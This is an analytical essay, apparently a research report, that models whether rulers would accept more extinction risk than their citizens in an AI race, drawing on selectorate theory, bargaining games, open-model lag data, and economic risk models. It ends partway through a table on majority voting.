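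The way a model treats negotiation also matters. If countries can pay to avoid war, as in Jackson and Morelli's model, a country known for caution could face more demands. In Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model, a leader decides whether to take up an opportunity for a dispute, and the other country cannot pay him to decline. Such a model can explain why a leader is reluctant to fight, but it cannot show whether two countries would reach a settlement. Bausch's simulation includes bargaining and still produces peace between democracies, which suggests that the result does not always depend on leaving bargaining out.

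The theory's authors do not appear to have published a direct reply to Arena and Nicoletti, though they did answer earlier critics. When Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone challenged the statistical evidence for the theory in 2008, Morrow and his co-authors responded in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review* with new tests intended to separate the effect of coalition size from that of other elements of democracy. Such tests can strengthen the evidence that coalition size matters, but they cannot resolve the objection that the theory's predictions about war do not follow from its assumptions.

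Direct evidence on whether coalition size affects the outbreak of war is also mixed. *Mobilization Follies in International Relations* (2019) examines 68 cases in which states publicly mobilised their armies, along with six mobilisations by Balkan states between 1878 and 1909. It finds no support for an association between the size of the winning coalition and whether war followed. The study concerns weak states that tried to use mobilisation as a bargaining tool, and a sample of 68 cases could easily miss a moderate effect. Still, if selectorate theory explained most decisions about war, some association would probably have appeared in these cases.

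The theory's claim about private rewards holds up best against these objections. A leader who needs only a few supporters can reward them generously at little cost, but a leader who needs millions cannot. It is less certain what a leader with a large coalition will provide instead. If Arena and Nicoletti are right about club goods, a democratic leader might seek gains from AI that go mainly to his own party's voters, such as investment in their regions. He could then refuse a settlement that was good for the country because it benefited the other party's voters just as much.

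The predictions about war and effort are less robust because they depend on what victory brings. If AI dominance mainly provided security and general prosperity, a leader with a small coalition would gain little by spending much of his budget to win it. But he might race harder than any democratic leader if dominance brought money and power that his supporters could divide among themselves.

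## Which gains from AI a ruling group can keep for itself

*Dyadic Conflict* (Krainin and Ramsay, 2018) models two countries bargaining over a prize that is partly a public good, such as secure territory, and partly a private good, such as oil income, that goes only to the elite. In an oligarchy the elite decides whether to accept an offer and cares about both parts, while in a democracy an ordinary voter decides and cares only about the public part.

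War is possible because one country does not know how strong its opponent is. The first country makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A safe offer is generous enough for even a strong opponent to accept. A risky offer concedes less, so a weak opponent accepts it but a strong one rejects it, which leads to war.

For example, suppose the public part is worth 20, war costs each side 3, and the opponent is equally likely to have a 60% or a 30% chance of winning. If nothing private is at stake, a strong opponent expects 9 from war (60% of 20, minus 3) and a weak one expects 3. The safe offer of 9 leaves the first country with 11. The risky offer of 3 leaves it with 17 if the opponent is weak, but leads to a war worth 5 to it if the opponent is strong, for an average of 11. The first country therefore has no reason to prefer either offer, whatever the two regimes are.

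The example now also includes a private gain worth 10 to each member of whichever elite gets all of it, and the two elites are the same size. The table gives the average value of each offer to the first country's decision-makers.

| First country | Opponent | Safe offer | Risky offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oligarchy | Oligarchy | 15 | 16.5 |
| Oligarchy | Democracy | 21 | 18 |
| Democracy | Oligarchy | 15 | 12.5 |
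| Democracy | Democracy | 11 | 11 |

Two oligarchies now risk war, because each loses more by conceding too much to a weak opponent when the prize is larger, while war does the same damage. An oligarchy facing a democracy keeps all the private gains in any peaceful deal, so it has more to lose by fighting. A democracy facing an oligarchy can secure peace by offering private goods that its own voters do not value.

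Private gains from AI could therefore help the United States and China reach a settlement if they are a mixed pair, with one democracy and one oligarchy. The United States could offer Chinese leaders revenue or contracts that matter little to American voters. But if American officials or firms expect to profit privately from winning, the two countries are more like a pair of oligarchies.

The size of each elite also affects the likelihood of war. As in selectorate theory, rewarding a small elite takes few resources if the rewards are private goods. If the opponent's elite is much larger than the first country's, rewarding it takes fewer resources with public goods, and a larger private share of the gains can then make war less likely, even between oligarchies. Partial reform can make war more likely, because adding members to a small elite, or letting the public tax some of its gains, leaves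 each member with less from any given offer, so the elite demands more.

Krainin and Ramsay test the model on territorial claims between 1816 and 2001, leaving out the world wars and, in the main test, the Cold War. They use natural resources to represent the private part of the gains. When one non-democracy claimed land from another, deadly clashes occurred in 0.8% of years without resources and 2.3% with them, by their simplest estimate. When the target was a democracy, the figure was about 0.1% either way. The presence of resources was associated with more violence between non-democracies, as predicted, but violence against democracies did not fall as predicted. The difference between the two kinds of target is no longer statistically significant in the most demanding version of the test. A second test, on the size of elites, covers only 39 claims, and one of its two results mostly disappears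 when controls are added.

In the model, war is least likely when elites keep large private gains in peacetime but cannot keep the spoils of war. An AI settlement could therefore let leaders profit from the agreement while domestic law reserved any gains from dominance for the public. This would be easier to arrange where courts can enforce the law against a leader than where he can rewrite it after winning.

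A country can also exclude foreigners from the gains. Fearon, in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2008), argues that two democracies at a similar economic level have little to gain from conquest if the winner must give the conquered people equal rights. He also considers colonialist democracies, which exploit conquered subjects and divide the proceeds among their own citizens. AI dominance could resemble the colonial case, since a winner could charge foreigners for access without giving them a vote. Ordinary citizens would then share the gains, and their leader would not need an unusual private reward to want those gains.

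### Sorting the gains

The same gain from AI can be private or public, depending on what a government does with it.

| Gain | How a ruling group could reserve it | How it could reach everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Give chips and electricity to favoured firms | Sell capacity to anyone, or build public data centres |
| Model weights | Keep them secret and choose who has access | Publish them |
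| Contracts and licences | Award them to friends | Hold open bidding and license anyone who qualifies |
| Military and intelligence superiority | Protect the rulers from domestic opponents | Defend the whole country under independent oversight |
| Medical knowledge | Restrict treatment to chosen clinics | Publish the research and fund treatment |
| Cheaper services | Protect a monopoly that keeps prices high | Allow competition |

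Some of these gains are much easier to reserve than others. Computing power is among the easier ones, because a chip doing one job cannot do another at the same time and guards can keep people out of a data centre. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are harder to reserve because they cost almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Reserving them depends on secrecy, and a developer who has published them cannot take them back. It is also hard to hide which drug cures a disease once doctors are using it, though a government could still control the supply.

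Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease by pointing a phone at a leaf. The AI model runs on the phone without a signal, so no company or government can cut the farmers off by shutting down a server. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open models in 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have made it easier for a ruling group to keep this kind of technology for itself.

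A ruling group can also profit from AI that everybody uses. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which automation makes some goods cheaper while the supply of others, such as land or energy connections, stays fixed. Suppose a household spends 60 on automated goods and 40 on land, and the price of automated goods halves. If the household then buys one and a half times as many, it spends 45 on them and has 55 left to bid for land, so landowners gain. If it buys two and a half times as many, it has only 25 left, and landowners lose. In cases like the first, rulers who owned the land or the grid connections could collect much of the benefit of cheap AI without restricting access to it.

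### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, give a rough measure of how quickly capability spreads. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in scores is about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months, so the lag has recently grown slightly.

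*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index. It puts the lag on 3 December 2026 at 93 days for the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and at 177 days for the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also warns that some private testers may have run open models through outside providers that made the models perform worse. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, and a ruling group with access to a laboratory could use those models first.

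Cheap substitutes limit what the owner of a leading model can charge. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 was three index points behind the leading closed model and cost 60% as much. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge two Chinese open models capable of many of the tasks that brought the American company Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports further price cuts by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax, although the largest figure, a 70% reduction in cost, is MiniMax's own claim.

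A lead that lasts only a few months is worth little to a leader who wants money. In the earlier example, a victory that multiplied his share of the country's wealth by 2.7 lowered his break-even win probability from 0.73 to 0.50. If competitors ended that advantage after four months, and he judged the result over ten years, his break-even probability would be about 0.72. But he would keep the full reward if he used those four months to make himself impossible to remove, or if his country stayed four months ahead indefinitely and the lead itself brought in the money.

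Computing power spreads more slowly than models do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. As models become cheap, more of the profit may go to whoever owns the chips. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* adds that a fixed stock of chips keeps earning a rent only while demand is high enough to use all its capacity. Building more chips or using them more efficiently could end the rent.

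All these figures come from a period in which no one has dominated AI. Capability spreads today because competing companies choose to publish their models and governments let them. A dominant country could ban publication at home, cut off its rivals' supply of chips or threaten anyone who released a strong model. The figures are therefore good evidence that a small lead brings few lasting gains, but weak evidence about the gains from dominance.

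### Revenue that needs no workers

AI could also make rulers less dependent on their citizens, even without any victory abroad. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future AI economy with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. A government that taxes workers has a reason to build schools and courts, because productive citizens pay more tax. A government that lives on oil needs only enough workers to extract and export it. They argue that if AI replaced most labour, governments and companies would lose their reason to invest in people.

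*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument beyond taxes. States also need people to staff the security services and the legal system, and AI could replace them in those jobs too, which would shrink what selectorate theory calls the winning coalition.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By that measure, most rich democracies still depend heavily on their people.

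Some oil states have treated their citizens much better than others. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two poor countries that each came under a long-ruling autocrat in the 1970s. Between 1995 and 2014, both received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman expanded its public services, and deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and the rate fell only from 263 to 109.

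Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share wealth when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would survive advanced AI, since better surveillance could expose plots and autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. Democracy may be a stronger protection. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

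A reader replying to *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong objects that Norway and Congo, another pair in the essays, differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions explain their different outcomes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match, but two countries are still too few to prove it. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates poverty in Oman when it lists the country among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

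Revenue without workers does not by itself give a ruler a reason to race, because he could also collect it under a settlement. If he kept a fifth of the country's wealth whether it settled, won or lost, he would be unbiased in Jackson and Morelli's sense, and his break-even win probability would stay at 0.73. If the settlement came with public accounts that cut his share to a tenth, but he still kept a fifth if the country won or lost, that probability would fall to 0.42.

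The rules for sharing AI wealth should therefore cover gains from dominance as well as from a settlement. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) urges governments to establish public claims on AI profits early, before companies and contracts become entrenched. It cites state investment funds in Norway, Singapore and Abu Dhabi as evidence that governments can turn concentrated income into public assets. A fund that took the same share of AI income after a settlement as after a victory would not encourage the leader to race.

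### Enough for the coalition and the public

Abundance could make sharing so cheap that even a selfish ruler would do it. If a settlement made a country a thousand times richer, 1% of its new wealth would be ten times its wealth today. A ruling group with logarithmic utility could give that 1% to the public and lose only 0.01 units of utility, less than a fiftieth of what citizens in the earlier example gain by winning instead of settling. It could spend another 1% on supporters who might otherwise want a bid for dominance.

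Drago and Laine accept that abundance would soften competition and could leave people materially comfortable. But they argue that greed and competitive pressure have no natural limit, and that people without power cannot count on an arrangement lasting. They also warn that a country that taxed AI to pay its citizens an income might fall behind countries that did not. This danger is greatest during a race, when spending on the public leaves less money for competing, and an enforceable settlement would reduce it.

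As Drexler conceded, however, growth cannot supply everything people want, and there would still be only one post of defence minister. Under a settlement, a ruler can satisfy supporters who want money at almost no cost, but he may be able to satisfy those who want to run other countries only by winning.

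## Models in which losing control of AI kills rulers and citizens alike

A ruling group may keep the gains from AI for itself, but if an AI system kills everyone, the rulers die too. This is a good reason to doubt that rulers will be much more reckless than their citizens. How much the risk of dying restrains a dictator depends on how much he gains by winning compared with what he loses by dying. His tolerated extinction risk is the highest chance of human extinction at which he would still rather race than accept a settlement.

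In the example of two countries dividing a 1,000-fold increase in resources, suppose one country has a 60% chance of winning the race if everyone survives it, and extinction has a utility of −10, with today's position at 0. Settling is worth 6.91 to a citizen. Racing is worth 0.6 × 7.50 + 0.4 × 5.30 = 6.62 even with no risk of extinction, so the citizen never races.

A leader with a private payoff of 3 from winning values the same race at 6.62 + 0.6 × 3 = 8.42. If p is the chance of extinction, he races when

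(1 − p) × 8.42 − 10p > 6.91

which is true for any p below about 8%.

| Leader's situation | Tolerated extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Gains 3 by winning | 8% |
| Gains 3 by winning and loses 3 by settling | 24% |
| Gains 3 by winning, and extinction costs him only 2 | 14% |
| All of these together | 43% |

Even with better odds of winning, citizens would accept much less risk than the leader. If victory were certain unless everyone died, they would accept a 3.4% chance of extinction and he would accept 17.5%. But a leader who thought extinction ten times as bad (−100 rather than −10) would race at 60% odds of victory only if the risk of extinction was below 1.4%. The prospect of dying along with the citizens therefore strongly restrains a ruler who thinks extinction is far worse than any other outcome for him, but has less effect on one who fears a settlement nearly as much.

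The third row represents a leader with little time left to live. He loses fewer years if everyone dies, but he also has fewer years to enjoy a victory. If his short remaining life reduced everything at stake to a fifth, including his reward for winning, he would still tolerate an 8% risk. If he valued a place in history as much as ever while everything else shrank to a fifth, he would tolerate a 34% risk.

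### Why rivals match each other's recklessness

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studies rivals who are already competing and cannot choose a settlement. Each player decides how tightly to restrict his own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger, but everyone dies if any player loosens them past a threshold that nobody knows, so the danger depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

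If everyone survives, the players compete for a prize, and the player with the stronger technology is more likely to win. The parameter α measures how decisive a small advantage is. When α is 3, a player whose technology is 10% stronger than his only rival's wins 57% of the time. When α is 30, he wins 95% of the time. Surviving without the prize is worth 0, extinction is worth −1, and winning is worth π, which can differ between players. With a π of 0.1, a player values winning a tenth as much as survival.

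If one player is more careful than his rival, the rival's choice already exposes him to the greater danger. He can loosen his own restrictions to the rival's level without adding to that danger, and doing so improves his chance of winning. All players therefore choose the same level of restriction in any equilibrium where they do not choose at random. The player with the highest π determines which levels can be equilibria, because he is the first to gain from loosening restrictions further, and the others then follow him.

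In Polborn's numerical example, the risk of extinction rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. In the safest equilibrium, two players who both have a π of 0.1 run a 6.7% risk when α is 3 and a 42% risk when α is 30. They would have the same even chance of winning if both chose complete safety, but each would then be tempted to loosen its restrictions slightly more than the other. *Information Hazards in AI Races* similarly finds that more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most of the conditions it examines.

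In the running example, citizens value winning over losing at 2.20 units and surviving a defeat over dying at 15.30, so their π is 0.14. The leader's private payoff raises his π to 0.34. With α at 3, two leaders who shared their citizens' preferences would run a 9% risk. If only one of them had the private payoff, the risk would be 18%. The faithful leader would loosen his restrictions as far as the other, so an observer could not tell from their policies which of them was serving himself.

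The 9% figure also shows that, without a settlement, citizens' own preferences are enough to produce a dangerous race, even though citizens refused to race at any level of risk when they could settle.

Polborn assumes that the players choose once, at the same time, and that the only drawback of safety is a weaker technology. It is also always an equilibrium for every player to be completely reckless, because one careful player cannot protect anyone, but players who move in turn can avoid this outcome. He finds that the risk is highest with two rivals when π is no more than 1. In the first example, having ten players instead of two lowers the risk from 6.7% to 2.6%, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat everyone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the opposite for firms that divide scarce resources between speed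 and safety, because splitting the industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Adding a third AI power therefore would not reliably reduce the danger.

### When the rival will race anyway

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a worse catastrophe may not deter anyone once a race has begun. In his model, a country can deploy AGI first or let its rival do so. It suffers the same catastrophe if either system goes wrong, so the harm cancels out when it compares the two options. It then considers only whether it would rather be first or second, and being second is worth almost nothing. Tan calls the conditions in which countries deploy AGI despite expecting to end up worse off the "suicide region". He expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings because they don't reduce what the winner gains.

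Roussel and colleagues conclude that a high enough cost does justify a pause. They differ from Tan largely because a country in their model can reduce the danger by pausing. They give a racing country a 15% risk of catastrophe and treat a pause as the safest choice. The disagreement is therefore about how much one country's restraint lowers the total risk. Tan's assumption fits a rival that is about to deploy and will not wait. Their model is closer to the case of a country with a long lead whose own project creates most of the danger.

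Most real cases probably fall in between. Suppose the rival in the running example will race whatever happens, and that this alone creates a 10% risk of extinction. If the first country stops, it is certain to lose. Its citizens would now accept up to 7 percentage points of additional risk for a 60% chance of winning, and the leader with a private payoff of 3 would accept up to 15. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly predicts that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A leader who wanted his citizens to support a dangerous race could therefore try to convince them that no settlement was possible.

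### What wealth and longer lives are worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk a society should accept to have advanced AI. In his first example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should continue using AI.

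As people become richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. With logarithmic utility, this happens after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much as today and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a relative risk aversion of 2, it happens after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should not start in either case.

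Jones also considers a single gamble that society takes when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% annual growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a relative risk aversion above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption adds little for people who are already comfortable. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, matters much more because people are then exchanging a risk to their lives for longer lives.

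These cutoffs compare having AI with not having it, but a settlement would also provide AI. Compared with a settlement, winning a race for dominance only raises a country's share of the new total from half to 90%. With a relative risk aversion of 2 and Jones's value of life, a citizen certain of victory would accept an extinction risk of only about one in 16,000 for that larger share, though the same citizen could sensibly accept nearly 5% to have AI at all.

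Wealth should make rulers more careful too. In Jones's model, with logarithmic utility and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the average American would use AI for 40 years, while someone who already consumed 55 times the average would stop immediately. Greed is therefore a poor explanation for why a rich ruler would risk extinction. Fear of being killed is a better one, because wealth doesn't weaken it. If settling carried a 20% chance that his successors would kill him, and racing removed that danger, a ruler who cared only about surviving would accept an extinction risk of up to 20%.

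The running example assumes −10 for extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure would be about −6 for an average American, which would raise the risk the leader tolerates from 8% to 10%.

### Age and the cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to develop it, developing it would increase people's life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 97%.

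That figure depends heavily on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, it falls to 44%. At that rate, it is 34% for someone who would otherwise have 60 years left and 76% for someone with 10. People may also value additional years less when they already expect many. Bostrom represents this with a mild curve from health economics, which alone would lower the 97% to about 93%.

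A settlement might delay these medical gains rather than prevent them. Suppose it delayed them by five years and made AI completely safe. Without discounting, someone with 40 years left to live would accept an extinction risk of about 11% to avoid the delay, because he might die while waiting. Someone with 10 years left would accept about 39%. An old ruler who hoped to benefit from life extension could therefore have a strong private reason to race, even if he had no interest in dominance. An old citizen could have the same reason to favor racing, but he does not decide for the country.

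When safety work can reduce the danger, the best policy in many of Bostrom's models is to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He says that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. He notes exceptions, such as an old person who would rather wait for a grandchild's sake, or someone who wants to hurry for glory, profit or influence. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches the related conclusion that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

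Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, but in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct standpoint. Jones similarly notes that his calculations treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. Not everyone judges by their own life expectancy. Haggstrom, for example, is 58, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Finding out whether older leaders take more risks requires statistics on their behaviour.

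### Disasters a ruler could survive

Polborn suggests that the catastrophe in his model could also represent AI replacing most jobs so quickly that society breaks down. But the assumption that everyone suffers equally is hard to defend in that case, because a ruler may keep his income and his guards while millions of people are ruined.

For the leader with a private payoff of 3 and a 60% chance of winning if no disaster occurs, the table shows how his tolerance changes with what he would have left after a disaster.

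| Leader's position after the disaster | Highest chance of disaster he accepts |
|---|---|
| Dead with everyone else | 8% |
| As well off as today | 18% |
| As well off as after an ordinary defeat | 48% |
| As well off as under a settlement | Any |

In every row, the leader's citizens would refuse to race. The limit in the first row on the risk he would take applies only if he expects to die with them if control of AI is lost.

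How well a ruler is protected depends on the disaster and the regime. An elected leader could lose the next election because of mass unemployment, while an autocrat with loyal police and revenue from AI companies might remain safe, though he would be in more danger if the unemployed rebelled. In a war, soldiers and civilians usually face more danger than the ruler, but a defeated ruler may lose his office or his life. A permanent loss of political freedom might be catastrophic for citizens but benefit the ruler by making him harder to remove.

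*The IAEA Solution*, a study of technology races, notes that new technologies often bring private benefits while spreading the risks widely. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) recounts that during the Cold War, pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, and false reports from American and Soviet warning systems brought the world close to nuclear war. The elected American government was therefore also willing to run catastrophic risks, including risks to people in neutral countries.

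Estimates of "catastrophic risk" from AI often combine extinction with disasters that some people would survive. Roussel and colleagues use a figure of 15%, which covers outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control, and put typical median forecasts of extinction at around 5%. The leader in the table would settle if the whole 15% were extinction, but he would race if only 5% were extinction and the other 10% would leave him as well off as an ordinary defeat.

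### True risk and believed risk

A leader can act only on his own estimate of the risk. If he tolerates a risk of up to 8% and his advisers tell him it is 5%, he races, even if the true risk is 20%. A leader with no private payoff could make a similar mistake if he thought his country was almost certain to win. Better information might persuade either leader to stop, but it would not deter one who knew the danger and thought the prize was worth it.

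Polborn describes how hard it was to estimate a similar danger in the 1940s. Some physicists feared that an atomic bomb might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere or the ocean. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, at first thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. He later decided to continue if the chance was no more than about three in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision fantasy, because the main danger was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. An early hydrogen bomb test was two and a half times as powerful as predicted because its designers had overlooked the effect of one ingredient. He suggests that 1% might have been a more realistic estimate, more than 3,000 times Compton's limit.

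Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that Hitler disliked the idea of the earth turning into "a glowing star" under his rule, and that this contributed to the decision not to pursue the bomb. If Speer's memoir is right, the prospect of dying along with everyone else helped to restrain a dictator. The United States, a democracy, studied the same danger and went ahead. However, Speer published this account in 1970, and Hitler's dislike of the idea was only one of the reasons for the decision.

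Disagreement about the danger could worsen a race in the same way as disagreement about the prize. In Polborn's game, a player who underestimated the risk would loosen his restrictions further. Better-informed rivals would then have reason to do the same, since their own caution could no longer protect them, and the most optimistic government might end up setting the level of risk for everyone.

Leaders also have to judge what their rivals will do. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms and suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China. When the danger is high enough, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic stated the same preference in January 2026. If each firm immediately sees that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, but if the news arrives too slowly, they may race until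 disaster strikes.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be irrational and unable to stop. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection does not always help, because each firm may wait to see the other stop first. A hawkish reputation, which could win a country a better deal in Jackson and Morelli's model, is more dangerous here. Even a ruler who feared extinction as much as his citizens did might convince his rival that stopping was pointless if he cultivated such a reputation.

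## Whether a nation has one attitude to risk: theory and opinion surveys

A leader can be more reckless than his country only if the country itself has an attitude to risk. In the example of two countries dividing a 1,000-fold increase in resources, every citizen has the same preferences, so the country has them too and should race only if its chance of winning is above 73%. Real citizens differ in how cautious they are, what they own and how dangerous they think AI is. Economists have worked out when a group of such people still behaves like one person.

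### Sharing gains and losses

The economist Robert Wilson studied syndicates, his term for groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and then divide the result. His 1968 theory assumes that the members share gains and losses efficiently, meaning that no other division would help one member without hurting another. For some common utility functions, such a group behaves like a single person. *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (Wilson, 1967) had already given formulas for combining the members' risk preferences and beliefs in a special case.

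The simplest kind is exponential utility, under which a person's willingness to gamble does not depend on wealth and is described by one number, called risk tolerance. Someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000 will barely accept an even chance of winning $10,000 or losing $4,900. A group's risk tolerance is the sum of its members', so a hundred such people have a joint tolerance of $1 million. If they split the result equally, they will accept an even chance of winning $1 million or losing $490,000, a gamble that each of them would refuse alone.

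Members with different risk tolerances should share gains and losses in proportion to those tolerances. Suppose one partner has a tolerance of $30,000 and the other $10,000, and they can take an even chance of winning $40,000 or losing $19,000. Both will accept if the bolder partner takes three quarters of the gain or loss, but the cautious partner will refuse an equal split.

By this logic, a large country should care very little about the risk in a gamble worth a few billion dollars, provided everybody takes a share. AI dominance is different because the gamble covers most of what the country will own, so each citizen has a large stake even when the risk is spread across the population. If citizens have logarithmic utility and everyone's wealth changes in proportion to the country's, they all break even at 73%, and the country as a whole is as averse to the risk as each citizen.

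Eliashberg and Winkler point out in *Risk Sharing* that Wilson considers members who each care only about their own payoff. Wilson's theory does not fit a citizen who wants his country to win for its own sake.

### When a few people keep the gains

Suppose a group of owners holds a tenth of the country's wealth and would keep all the extra wealth that victory brings compared with a settlement. A settlement would make everyone 1,000 times richer. Victory would make the owners 9,000 times richer and everyone else 1,000 times richer, while defeat would make both groups 200 times richer. The owners want to race if the chance of winning is above 42%, but the other citizens do not want to race unless victory is certain.

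The country's total resources are the same as before, but 73% is no longer the right figure for either group. An enforceable promise to divide the extra gains in proportion to present wealth would return both groups to 73%. A country's attitude to risk therefore depends on its taxes and property laws as well as on how cautious its people are.

Companies have a similar problem. *Corporate Risk Attitudes* describes a study of oil exploration that recommended interviewing the manager responsible for a decision to find out his risk tolerance, and gave a quarter of the unit's annual budget as a rough estimate of it. But managers in the same firm often have very different attitudes, so whether the firm drills may depend on who decides. Shareholders can protect themselves by investing in many firms, but citizens cannot spread their risk across countries in the same way.

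Sharing a risk of extinction does not make it smaller for each person. If a hundred people share a loss of $490,000, each loses $4,900, but if they share a 1% risk of extinction, each still faces a 1% risk. People who are more willing to take risks also cannot take a larger share of it to protect those who are more cautious.

Paying cautious citizens to accept the risk might not work. In Jones's model, no amount of money would persuade someone with a relative risk aversion of 3 to accept a 5% risk of extinction, while someone with almost logarithmic utility would accept it for AI that raised consumption by 10% a year. Whether a government ran that risk or refused it, it would have to override one of them.

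Differences in belief are also a problem. In a syndicate, members who disagree about the odds can bet with each other. If one member thinks the chance of success is 80% and another thinks it is 20%, and they have equal risk tolerances and exponential utility, the syndicate acts as if the chance were 50%. If the optimist's risk tolerance is three times the other member's, it acts as if the chance were 67%. The optimist takes more of the gains if the venture succeeds and more of the losses if it fails. Betting cannot settle a disagreement about extinction, because nobody would be alive afterward to pay or collect.

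### Adding up utilities

In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi combined citizens' preferences without requiring people to trade risks. He assumed that citizens and society all rank gambles by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every citizen is. His aggregation theorem shows that, under these assumptions, society's utility must be a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities. Society's attitude to risk therefore comes entirely from its citizens' attitudes.

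The theorem applies to extinction as well as money, but it does not determine the weights. Choosing them requires judging how one person's gain compares with another's loss. Mongin (2010) shows how an explicit assumption can supply such comparisons.

A rough judgment about how much weight to give each group is sometimes enough to choose between racing and settling. With a 60% chance of winning, each owner in the example gains 0.67 units of expected utility from racing instead of settling, and each other citizen loses 0.64. If one person in a thousand is an owner, racing gives the larger total only if each owner counts about 950 times as much as anyone else. But if owners were half the population, equal weights would slightly favor racing, and giving the other citizens 5% more weight would favor settling.

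Amartya Sen objected that the theorem had little to do with utilitarianism, because the numbers that describe a person's choices between gambles may not measure how well his life goes. Mongin (1994) argues that a restated version of the theorem answers at least one of Sen's main objections, and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) also defend the theorem's relevance. The dispute matters less for judging whether a leader takes gambles his citizens would refuse, since that question is about their choices.

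The theorem also holds only if everyone agrees on the probabilities. If they disagree, a whole country can support a policy that is bad for it. Suppose that an AI race will either help owners by 2 units and hurt workers by 3, or help workers by 2 and hurt owners by 3. Each group is 90% sure that it will benefit, so each expects to gain 1.5 units. Everyone votes to race, although the country loses 1 unit in total whichever group is right. A leader could create such support by promising the gains to both groups.

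### Majority votes that go in circles

Majority rule does not require comparing different people's utilities, but it may produce no answer. Suppose three equal groups choose among racing (R), a settlement (S) and a pause in AI development (P).

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident of winning | R | S | P |
| Hopeful about a deal | S | P | R |
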